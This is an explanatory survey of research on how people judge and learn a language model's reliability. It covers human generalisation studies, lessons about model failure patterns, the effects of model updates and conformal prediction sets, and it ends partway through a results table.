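The European Union's AI Act will require some of this information for high-risk AI systems, including those that banks use to assess people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, instructions for use must state a system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. "When appropriate", they must also give its performance for specific groups of people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most of the technical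 standards that would help companies comply were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The instructions are meant for the organisation that uses the system, so a bank could receive the 70% figure for self-employed applicants without its loan officers ever seeing it.

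## How people judge a language model's abilities from a few answers

Chatbot users rarely have a description of the model's behaviour or an accuracy figure for the kind of question they want to ask. They try a few questions and decide from the answers what else to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another.

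The *human generalization function* takes a question that a person has seen a model answer, along with the model's response, and returns the person's new belief about how likely the model is to answer some other question correctly. For example, someone who has seen a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to solve elementary maths problems, but still have no idea whether it can answer questions about Japanese literature.

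### How one answer changes expectations of another

Participants in an online survey read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, without knowing which model had answered. The questions came from 79 tasks in the MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard test collections and ranged from chemistry and law to logic puzzles.

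Most randomly chosen pairs did not change people's estimates, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 judgements in all.

On a final set of 492 question pairs, BERT predicted whether people would change their estimates with an AUC of 0.81. A simpler predictor that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, or 0.69 if it also used whether both questions came from the same task. People's generalisations therefore follow patterns that software can learn from the text of the questions. The 0.81 is probably higher than it would be for ordinary pairs, because the researchers built the final set from pairs that BERT had rated most or least likely to change people's estimates.

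Wrong answers seem to affect people more than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate, compared with 32% for a right answer. Difficulty also seems to matter. For example, a right answer to an easy question about colours was unlikely to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to.

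### Why a better model can give worse results

People use these expectations to choose questions they think a model can answer, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same questions. Vafa and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two imaginary models that both get all arithmetic questions right. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

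Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and each right answer earns one point. The user correctly works out that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, but assumes the stronger model can do all three kinds.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 100% | 67% |
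| Points if an error costs half a point | 100 | 150 |
| Points if an error costs nine points | 100 | −700 |

The user would still do better with the stronger model if the penalty for errors were small, but with the weaker one if it were large, even though the stronger model can answer everything the weaker one can. If she had known about the gap in the stronger model's abilities, she would have earned 200 points with it whatever the penalty.

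The cost of an error also determines how sure she should be before using a model. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs *α* points, using the model pays off on average when her probability *b* of getting a right answer is high enough:

$$b - \alpha(1-b) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad b > \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

If an error costs nine points, she should use the model only when she is more than 90% sure of it.

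### How eight models compared

Vafa and colleagues then tested eight models from 2023, including GPT-4, on the survey questions. They used BERT's predictions to estimate how likely people would have thought each right answer to be, and scored the match between these beliefs and the results:

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *b* is the estimated belief. The score is high when people would have trusted the right answers and doubted the wrong ones. The researchers divided the total by what someone with perfect foresight would have scored, so the highest possible result is 1. These are the results for four of the models, by how sure a user would need to be before using them:

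| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50% and 90%, but worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

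The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would have doubted the wrong answers. They would have been about 61% confident in Alpaca's wrong answers and 62% or 63% confident in GPT-4's. This small gap comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions.

At this level, making fewer mistakes also barely improves a model's score. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and people trust 36 of those answers, while another gets 20 wrong and people trust 13. The second model scores lower because people trusted 65% of its wrong answers instead of 60%, even though it misled them far less often.

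Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered a football puzzle about the players' positions, then failed another with almost the same wording. It also correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games. In both cases, survey participants who saw a right answer to the first question became more confident that the model would answer the second correctly.

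The ranking is weak evidence about current models, which get many more of these questions right. The survey findings may stay accurate for longer because they are about people, although Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalisations to change as they learn more about what language models can do.

### Expecting a model to find the same things hard

People may make these mistakes because they judge a model as they would another person. In a small follow-up on chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues told participants that the answers came from either people or AI systems, without saying which. When participants were more confident about a person's next answer, it was more often right. Their confidence was a less reliable guide to the AI systems' answers.

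In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux tested this idea with maths problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people find them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's performance, and their mistaken beliefs persisted even after seeing many results. They were less inclined to overuse the AI when the researchers made it seem less humanlike.

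People also tend to assume that an AI's abilities are correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they kept expecting this even after seeing evidence against it. Teaching people about an AI's errors may not prevent such overgeneralising, since participants in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) seem to have applied what they learned about sociology questions to questions about moral scenarios.

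### Errors that follow a simple rule

With enough practice, people can learn where a system fails if its errors follow a simple rule. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) describes the experiments behind the idea of an error boundary from the first section. Participants played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned them nothing.

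The researchers assigned the defects at random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its answers would break even on average. Players could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

One player faced a version of Marvin that failed on small circles. She first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour did not matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 of 100 rounds.

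Players earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two kinds. They also did better when the objects had fewer visible features. Exceptions to the pattern made learning harder. Players still improved with practice when Marvin failed on 85% of one kind of object and never on the others, but when it also failed on 15% of the others, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

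The bank's loan model from the first section has errors of this last kind, since it is wrong on 30% of self-employed borrowers and 5% of salaried ones. A loan officer would probably struggle to learn from experience alone that the model is weaker on self-employed borrowers. Ordinary users may also learn more slowly than these players did, because each version of the game had only 25 players and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying.

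### When an update changes the errors

In a longer game of 150 rounds, the researchers tested how an update affects people who have already learned a system's errors. They raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For other players, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. These players earned less than the researchers estimated they would have without the update.

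The payoffs show how this can happen. Over 100 objects, a player who knows exactly which 20 Marvin gets wrong accepts the other 80 answers and earns 320 cents. If an update leaves errors on only 15 of those 20 objects, the same strategy still earns 320 cents. But if the 15 errors are all on other objects and she doesn't notice, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones:

$$65 \times 4 - 15 \times 16 = 20 \text{ cents}$$

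Bansal measures the *compatibility* of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Ordinary training can produce low compatibility. In a test on credit risk, the researchers trained one model on 200 examples and another of the same type on 5,000. The second performed better overall but was wrong on about a third of the cases the first had got right, a compatibility of 66%. For predicting deaths in hospital, compatibility was 40%.

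Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

$$L_c = L + \lambda D$$

Here *L* is the usual measure of error that training tries to reduce, *D* is the same measure counted only on cases the old model got right, and *λ* sets how much weight *D* gets. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible and reduced performance only slightly. These models sorted cases into two classes, but a chatbot's users face a similar problem whenever its developer replaces the underlying model.

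### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Current AI systems fail on some tasks that people find easy and succeed on others that people find hard, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". If people expect tasks that are hard for them to be hard for a model too, an error on an easy task should reduce their reliance on the model more than an error on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction with 577 adults in the United States.

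Participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The software drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Their best strategy was therefore to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

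Seeing more errors lowered the bids. The last column shows what the chance would be worth if the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen:

| Errors in ten diagrams | Average bid | Value at the observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The bids fell by only 6 cents, although the value in the last column fell by 20. People may have bid less than this value because they had to write the instructions themselves and doubted they could do it well, or because they disliked the risk or the effort.

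Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.161). An effect of 2 or 3 cents is still possible, which would be about as large as the effect of two extra errors. On a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI significantly more than errors on hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

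Anthis and colleagues suggest that an unexpected pattern of errors may not put people off if it is clear enough. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. In this experiment, either pattern was easy to notice because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. This explanation fits the results from the Marvin game, where people coped well with simple rules. However, the average bids only measure how willing people were to use the tool. They don't show whether people chose the right diagrams for it.

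### Learning to spot bad translations

A system that produces text can make many more kinds of mistakes than Marvin could. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested what 45 people learned about a system that used Whisper, a speech model from 2022, to translate spoken French into written English.

For each of 16 passages, participants heard the French sentences and read the translations, then decided which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate AI system used the resulting text to answer a question about the passage. Participants earned up to 12 points for a correct answer, minus a share for each sentence they sent, and lost 6 points if they missed a translation error that led to a wrong answer. To do well, they had to send only the sentences with serious errors.

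People with intermediate or fluent French got better at this with practice. Those with only basic French did not, and tended to send away more and more sentences to be safe. Participants quickly learned to watch for incomplete or unnatural English and for noisy or ambiguous French. They had more trouble learning that the system was worse at sport than at science, even though they knew every passage was about one or the other. A reader can see an odd sentence on the page but has to compare results over many passages to notice a weak topic.

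Two groups of 15 people had extra help. One saw a transcript of the French words the system had recognised, and the other saw likely errors highlighted in the translation.

| Help | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

People shown highlights got the most questions right but had the lowest scores, because they often paid for a new translation of any sentence with a highlight. Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts are better for teaching people about the system. The evidence for this is thin. Transcripts seemed to help intermediate speakers, but fluent speakers who had them scored lower, and each group had only five or six people. The highlights were also better than most users would get in practice, because the software that made them had access to a correct English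 version.

### Knowing how a writing assistant works

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who know how a system works catch more of its mistakes. The 48 participants knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated and filtered its suggestions.

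Everyone then wrote a cover letter. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from 2023, and offered up to five suggestions at a time. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

People who watched the longer video did better on a test of how the assistant worked, but their finished letters contained significantly more language errors. Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6% had a planted mistake, compared with 14.6% in the other group (p = 0.084). Picking at random would have given about 40%, so both groups filtered out some of the flawed suggestions. Raters found no significant difference in the letters' relevance, clarity or tone.

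Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer video may have made people trust the assistant too much. People who saw it also found the assistant somewhat easier to use, although that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. But only 10 of the 24 people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 16 of 24 in the other group. When the researchers took this into account, the groups no longer differed significantly in how many flawed suggestions they accepted. In an earlier pilot with eight people, it was instead those who knew how the assistant worked who accepted fewer flawed suggestions, 11% compared with 22% for the rest.

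The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that such knowledge makes people careless, and no evidence that it helps them catch mistakes. The extra five minutes of video explained where suggestions came from, which does little to help people spot a misspelt word.

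## Teaching people where a language model fails

People who try to work out a language model's weak spots from a few answers often get them wrong. Developers could instead find the weak spots in test results and teach them to users. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this process in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They drew their lessons from the errors of real models, whereas Cabrera and colleagues tested behaviour descriptions with a simulated AI. The lessons helped people spot traffic lights in photographs, but did not help them answer exam questions with the language model GPT-3.5.

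### From errors to lessons

The first step is to find out how people already use the model. For the traffic-light task, 25 people judged blurred photographs taken from cars, first alone and then with an AI's answer, which they could adopt by pressing a button. The researchers collected data on 400 photographs this way and trained another model to estimate what people would do with the rest.

The software, called IntegrAI, then turns each photograph into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. The numbers work like coordinates, so similar photographs lie close together. IntegrAI searches for regions where people would do better if they changed their habits. The gain from teaching a rule about region *N* is

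$$G(N) = \text{errors with current habits} - \text{errors when following the rule}$$

Suppose people usually accept the AI's answers on 100 photographs of one kind and make 40 mistakes, but would make only 25 on their own. The rule "ignore the AI here" would gain 15 correct answers. If people already ignored the AI on these photographs, the rule would gain nothing, however bad the AI was. Other rules advise people to rely on the AI more. IntegrAI adds regions one at a time, avoiding very small or very large ones, and is designed to find regions where the same advice is best for at least half of the cases.

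GPT-3.5 then receives short descriptions of 15 cases inside each region and five outside it, and writes a summary that should distinguish the two groups. IntegrAI looks for two counterexamples, the outside case that best fits the summary and the inside case that fits it worst, and GPT-3.5 uses them to write a new summary. One region consisted of highways at night without cars. The first summary left out the empty road because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. IntegrAI then found a busy city street at night as a counterexample, and the final summary described the highway as uncongested.

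Before the lessons, people see a card with the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on groups where it does unusually well or badly. In each lesson, they judge a case from one region with the AI's help and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description of the region, the advice to use or ignore the AI, and how accurate people and the AI are there. At the end, they repeat any lessons they got wrong.

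### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on the photographs and on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. With each question, people saw GPT-3.5's answer and a one-sentence explanation. During the test, some groups also saw the advice for the relevant region beside the AI's answer.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
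|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised team accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042), although the paper's introduction puts the gain at 5.2%. It is less clear that learning the rules caused the gain. Another group practised with feedback on cases chosen by a different method, saw no descriptions, and reached 80.4%. That is 2.2 points below the group given the lessons, a difference that could easily be chance with about 50 people in each group.

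The descriptions were also vague. One region's description, "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", fits almost any photograph taken from a car. People may have improved mainly because they had practised judging blurred photographs and had seen the AI make mistakes.

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the participants and its explanations were convincing. The comparison group had also seen the introductory card, so it already knew something about where GPT-3.5 did well or badly.

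### Which patterns are worth teaching

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Nathan Stringham and colleagues investigated three possible explanations for this failure. GPT-3.5's errors might not follow any pattern worth teaching, the software might have described the patterns badly, or people might have learned the patterns without answering more questions correctly.

They used two measures to decide whether a *failure pattern*, a description of a kind of input on which a model is often wrong, is worth teaching:

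$$\text{share of errors} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{right answers in the group}}$$

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and software proposes two patterns:

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Share of errors | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting units of volume | 40 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
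| Problems with several steps | 150 | 450 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The second pattern includes most of the errors, but the model is still right on 75% of these questions, not much below its overall accuracy of 80%. A user who stopped using the model for them would lose 450 right answers to avoid 150 wrong ones. The first pattern includes fewer errors but is a much better reason to doubt the model.

Stringham and colleagues grouped questions by labels people had already given them, such as the subject. They treated a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model was wrong at least a third of the time. They did not require a group to contain a minimum share of the model's errors.

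By this standard, teachable patterns exist. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio above 0.5 in all five maths subjects in MMLU and in two health subjects, which accounted for 36.7% of its errors on health questions. On MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems covering 49 skills, five skills met the standard and accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, only one skill met the standard, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors.

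The error ratio is undefined when a model gets every question in a group wrong. The researchers left out one MathCAMPS skill with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the analysis, but a warning about such a skill would be especially useful. An ordinary error rate would avoid this problem.

### Finding the patterns automatically

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether software could recover these known patterns from a model's errors. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o the questions the model got wrong and ask what they had in common. Another method, D5, compared these with questions the model got right. Two others, IntegrAI and Mapper Graphs, grouped the questions by their embeddings before describing them.

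For each known pattern, another language model rated the closest description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). These are the average ratings, with a range for MathCAMPS because the researchers tested several models on it:

| Method | GPT-3.5, MMLU maths | GPT-3.5, MMLU health | MathCAMPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4o directly | 4.47 | 3.50 | 2.86–3.92 |
| D5 | 2.93 | 2.83 | 2.40–3.43 |
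| IntegrAI | 2.40 | 2.67 | 3.00–3.13 |
| Mapper Graphs | 4.53 | 1.67 | 3.00–3.67 |

The researchers found that descriptions rated 4 were generally detailed enough to use, while those rated 3 often left out something important. Asking GPT-4o directly therefore came close to recovering many of the patterns, but IntegrAI did not. Also giving the methods the model's step-by-step reasoning had mixed results.

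Stringham and colleagues conclude that poor descriptions may explain why the 2023 lessons failed. Their test was not entirely fair to IntegrAI, because they set it to look only for the model's errors, and it is meant to find cases where people rely on the model too much or too little. The ratings also don't account for false patterns, so a method could score well by listing the right patterns along with several wrong ones, which users would then learn too.

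*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested for both problems using invented model results, so all the weaknesses were known in advance. Its software sorts test questions into a tree of increasingly specific skills and picks out branches where accuracy is significantly below a chosen level. It identified the planted weaknesses more accurately than two earlier methods. On real results, it showed that GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those about geometry with trigonometry, or 0.33 and 1.04 wrong answers for each right one.

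A low test result may not reflect a weakness in the model. Zeng and colleagues also analysed Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a group of sensitive topics. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. A lesson based on this ranking would have steered users away from GPT-4 for the wrong reason.

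Newer software, such as *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), also writes its own test questions. It alternates between new topics and variations on questions the tested model has failed, then groups the failures. To describe the pattern in a group, a language model is given typical failures, borderline failures and similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. Human raters gave the descriptions high marks for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. But for the five models tested, between 32% and 51% of the failures did not fit any group, so a user who learned every pattern would still have no warning of them.

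Software can also group errors by cause instead of topic. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues sorted about 7,000 errors by 83 models into 17 types, including faulty reasoning, misreading the task and leaving out something the user had asked for. Some of these types might be easier for users to apply, since they can often check an answer for a missing part without knowing whether the model is weak on its topic. In the speech translation study by Han and colleagues, people learned to notice incomplete sentences more easily than weak topics.

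### What 20 people learned

For the third explanation, Stringham and colleagues gave 20 people lessons with the same descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had used. Before the lessons, participants read 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use the AI for each one, would not use it or were uncertain. After the lessons, they judged the same questions again in a random order. They never had to solve the questions themselves.

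The scores of 18 of the 20 participants went up. The average improvement was large compared with how much it varied between people (Cohen's *d* = 0.88, p = 0.0009). The results differed greatly between subjects:

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
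| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

With one exception, people improved only in subjects that the descriptions mentioned. In other subjects, they seem to have applied lessons that did not fit. They had learned that the model did well on sociology and may have assumed the same about moral scenarios. Before the lessons, they predicted that the model would fail on 16 of the moral questions they saw, but on only three afterwards. A warning about calculations may also have discouraged them from using the model for machine learning and statistics.

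Much of the overall gain may come from how the researchers scored five of the questions. These matched none of the lessons, and the correct response was apparently to recognise that no lesson applied. Nobody could have known this before the lessons, and accuracy on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. If they counted towards the overall score, they alone raised it by about 16 percentage points:

$$\frac{5 \times 0.63}{20} \approx 0.16$$

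The average gain was 11 points for participants with a graduate-level background in computer science and 20 points for the others. On these figures, the average change on the remaining 15 questions was between a 6-point loss and a 6-point gain.

It is also unclear what the test measured. Stringham and colleagues describe the score as accuracy in anticipating the model's failures, but also write that they judged people on choosing the correct options "based on the onboarding", meaning the lessons. If the lessons determined the correct options, people could score well by remembering what they were taught, even on questions where GPT-3.5 behaved differently.

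The study had no comparison group without lessons, so some of the change could come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited through the researchers' personal network. The researchers had first run a pilot with six online workers but trusted only two of them to have understood the task. Ordinary users might therefore learn less from the same lessons, although participants without advanced computer science training gained more than the others, which suggests the opposite.

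Still, the improvement on global facts and sociology suggests that some of the 2023 descriptions were clear enough to learn from, so poor descriptions are probably not the only reason the original lessons did not raise team accuracy.

### Why predicting failures may not improve decisions

As with behaviour descriptions, a user who ignores the model on a group of questions gains only if she is more accurate there than it is. With an error ratio of *r*, the model is right on a share 1/(1 + *r*) of the group, so her own accuracy *h* must satisfy

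$$h > \frac{1}{1+r}, \quad\text{or}\quad r > \frac{1-h}{h}$$

The error ratio at which a warning becomes useful therefore depends on who receives it:

| Person's own accuracy | Error ratio above which she should ignore the model |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 53% | 0.89 |
| 67% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

People working alone on Mozannar and colleagues' exam questions were right about 53% of the time. At the cut-off of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used, the model is still right on two thirds of the questions in the group. A typical participant who learned that pattern and answered those questions herself would therefore score about 14 percentage points lower on them than if she had accepted the model's answers despite the warning.

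This could explain how people might learn where GPT-3.5 fails without their team accuracy improving. But Stringham and colleagues did not measure team accuracy. The evidence therefore comes from two separate groups of people, and nobody has shown that the same users both learned the patterns and failed to benefit.

The lessons should be more useful when people can get help elsewhere. In Han and colleagues' translation game, a player who suspected an error could pay for a professional translation. The game included only passages for which a professional translation led to the right answer, so buying one was always useful when a warning was correct. A chatbot user who doubts an answer about the law could similarly ask a lawyer, but the warning must be reliable enough to justify the cost.

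### How long a lesson stays true

When Stringham and colleagues published their study in December 2025, GPT-3.5 was more than two years old. Its weakness at maths was real, but anyone who still avoided language models for maths because of it would be making a mistake. Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to compare four OpenAI models on questions designed to make them fail:

| Model | Release | Error rate | Groups of similar failures |
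|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 |

Some weaknesses persisted from one model to the next, while others were replaced by narrower ones. One of the groups for GPT-5.2 concerned a detail of EPR spectroscopy, a laboratory technique. Few users will ever ask about it, so a lesson on it would be accurate but almost useless to most people.

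The fall from 16 groups to five may overstate the change, because the number depends on how researchers look for failures. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 wrote the questions, ProbeLLM found ten groups for GPT-5.2. The number also didn't fall for every company's models. Mistral's small models became more accurate between 2023 and 2025, but the first and last both had 16 groups.

As in the Marvin game, an update can make a useful lesson harmful, and users may not know that the model has changed. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists three versions of GPT-4o released between May and November 2024, and warns that the default version can change with each release. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update changed a system.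 He adds that copies of one system can diverge if sites update them separately. A doctor could therefore learn a system's weaknesses at one hospital and find that the lesson is wrong at another.

Finding new patterns after each update is fairly cheap. ProbeLLM's test questions cost less than 10 cents each, so the 500 that Huang and colleagues used per model would cost under $50. Teaching users the new patterns takes more effort, because they have to set aside time and unlearn the old ones. Developers may also need to reach new users quickly. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), an analysis of chat logs, found that people settle into how they phrase requests within three to five sessions. Their beliefs about what a model can do might settle just as fast, though the study did not show this.

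Software could instead show up-to-date advice beside each answer, so nobody would have to remember it. Mozannar and colleagues' experiment included recommendations of this kind. On the exam questions, people who saw them without lessons were right 69.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% for people who saw just the AI's answer and explanation. They also took about six seconds longer per question. The difference in accuracy was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Better descriptions might also have helped, since one warning covered "algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", which is too broad to be much use.

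## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Warnings about a model's weak spots only help if someone has found them and described them well. A prediction set can convey uncertainty without any description, because it shows the user several possible answers when the model is uncertain about an input and may show only one when it is confident. *Conformal prediction*, introduced by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, lets developers choose in advance how often these sets will leave out the right answer.

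### How conformal prediction builds a set

Suppose a model identifies household objects in photographs by giving each possible answer a probability. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the developer sets aside 99 photographs that she did not use for training and whose right answers she knows. She gives each one a score:

$$s = 1 - p$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. If a photograph shows a mug and the model gave "mug" 92%, the score is 0.08. A high score means the model gave the right answer a low probability.

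She then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks one as a threshold. With *n* calibration examples and an error rate of *α*, she takes the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest score.

For a new photograph, the software scores every possible answer in the same way and includes all those at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 15%:

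| | Mug | Bowl | Bucket | Vase | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 92% | 5% | 2% | 1% | Mug |
| Second photograph | 40% | 30% | 18% | 12% | Mug, bowl, bucket |

The right answer for the new photograph also has a score, although we don't know which answer is right. If the photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the right answer.

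This argument holds even for a poor model, which can have the same error rate as a good one but will produce larger sets. It assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration examples, so the guarantee no longer holds if, say, users start sending blurrier photographs.

Prediction sets are most useful when there are many possible answers. The bank's loan model has only two, so if a set contains both, the loan officer learns only that the model is uncertain.

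### A promise about many cases

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which a prediction set contains the true answer. A coverage of 90% is a promise about the system over many inputs, not about the case in hand. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 99% of easy cases, which make up 80% of the total, but for only 54% of hard ones:

$$0.8 \times 99\% + 0.2 \times 54\% = 90\%$$

The system meets its guaranteed error rate overall, but in a hard case the set has little more than an even chance of containing the right answer. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that even researchers who apply the method sometimes wrongly describe it as giving "individualized" uncertainty.

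The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A particular system calibrated on 99 examples could easily have a long-run coverage of 87% or 93%, while one calibrated on 10,000 would usually be within half a percentage point of 90%.

No method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions about the data. Developers can guarantee it for groups by calculating a separate threshold for each, but they need enough examples of every group. With fewer than nine examples of an answer and a target error rate of 10%, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the software has to include that answer in every set.

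This is a serious problem for plant identification, as Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) show in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*. One of their datasets has 1,081 species, many with only a handful of photographs. A single threshold produces short sets that often omit rare species, while a separate threshold for each species produces sets too long for anyone to check. One of their solutions is a weighted average of the two kinds of threshold.

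### Sets of varying length compared with lists of three

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make better decisions with these sets. They registered their main hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 450 people for three tasks. In one, people saw a photo of an everyday object from an odd angle for 0.22 seconds and identified the object. In another, they chose which of ten sentiments a Reddit comment expressed. In the third, they decided what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to.

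For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the error rate for the conformal sets to the rate at which the lists of three missed the right answer on calibration data. Participants knew the coverage but not the model's probabilities or its ranking of the answers. They could choose an answer outside the set, and learned the right answer after each choice.

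| | Images | Sentiment | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer is right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| List of three contains the right answer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
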